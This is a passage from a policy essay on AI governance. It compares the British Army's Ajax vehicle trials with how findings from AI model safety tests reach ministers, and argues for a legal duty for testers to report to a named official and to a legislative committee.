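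The ministry changed the vehicles and restarted the trials. In early November 2025 Luke Pollard, the minister responsible, declared that Ajax had reached initial operating capability, meaning the Army had enough working vehicles and trained crews to deploy. About two weeks later, around 30 soldiers became ill after using Ajax in an exercise on Salisbury Plain. The Army stopped using it while investigators looked for the cause. Pollard said senior officials had assured him in writing that the vehicle was safe. In January 2026 he withdrew the declaration.

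Ajax shows why naming a minister responsible for the decision isn't enough. Pollard was that minister, and he asked for assurance before he acted. Senior officials gave him a conclusion, when he might have learned more from the trial crews' own reports. AISI's results also pass through several people before reaching a minister, and each has a reason to simplify. They could easily remember that the model "succeeded in every completed run" but leave out that a router error made the attack easier and that the test doesn't show how the model would perform against active defenders.

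AI testers have one advantage over the Ajax crews. Their employer isn't trying to get the product into service, so it has less reason to suppress bad news. That advantage shrinks when the government wants its country's companies to beat foreign rivals, or wants to use the model itself.

### What turns a finding into action

The US government already had the power to block a model and used that power on Mythos and Fable. The testers worked in the same department as the officials who formally took the decision, but nothing connected the two groups. A power to block does not by itself ensure that anyone uses test results. Without a duty to consult the testers, it can simply give lobbyists a decision worth trying to influence.

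Britain's AISI can reach the prime minister within a day, but he can only respond to an American model by persuading the company or asking Parliament for a new law. Such a law could keep the model off the British market but could not stop the company from using it in California. The European Commission's power to withdraw a model has much the same limit.

A duty to report seems the easiest of the missing pieces to add, and the Pentagon's rule is a good one to copy. Before a decision about a model, the testers would send a named official their findings, their doubts and the main limits of the test. The official would have to reply in writing within a few days. A committee of the legislature would receive both documents, in secret if they described a dangerous method. In the United States, such a law would have made it much harder to silence the centre in June 2026, since Congress would have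 received the assessments whether or not the public did.

This would not guarantee good decisions, since the Navy bought its ships despite having the test office's warnings. But it would make a finding harder to overlook, which seems to be what happened for almost two years with Ajax, and it would leave a record of anyone who deliberately ignored it.

The power to block a release matters most when a company and a government disagree about its danger and the release can't be undone. For example, if open weights could help someone make a pathogen, a warning is little use once the files are on thousands of computers. In most other cases the company can still fix or withdraw the model, and a finding known to a minister and the public may be enough to make it do so.
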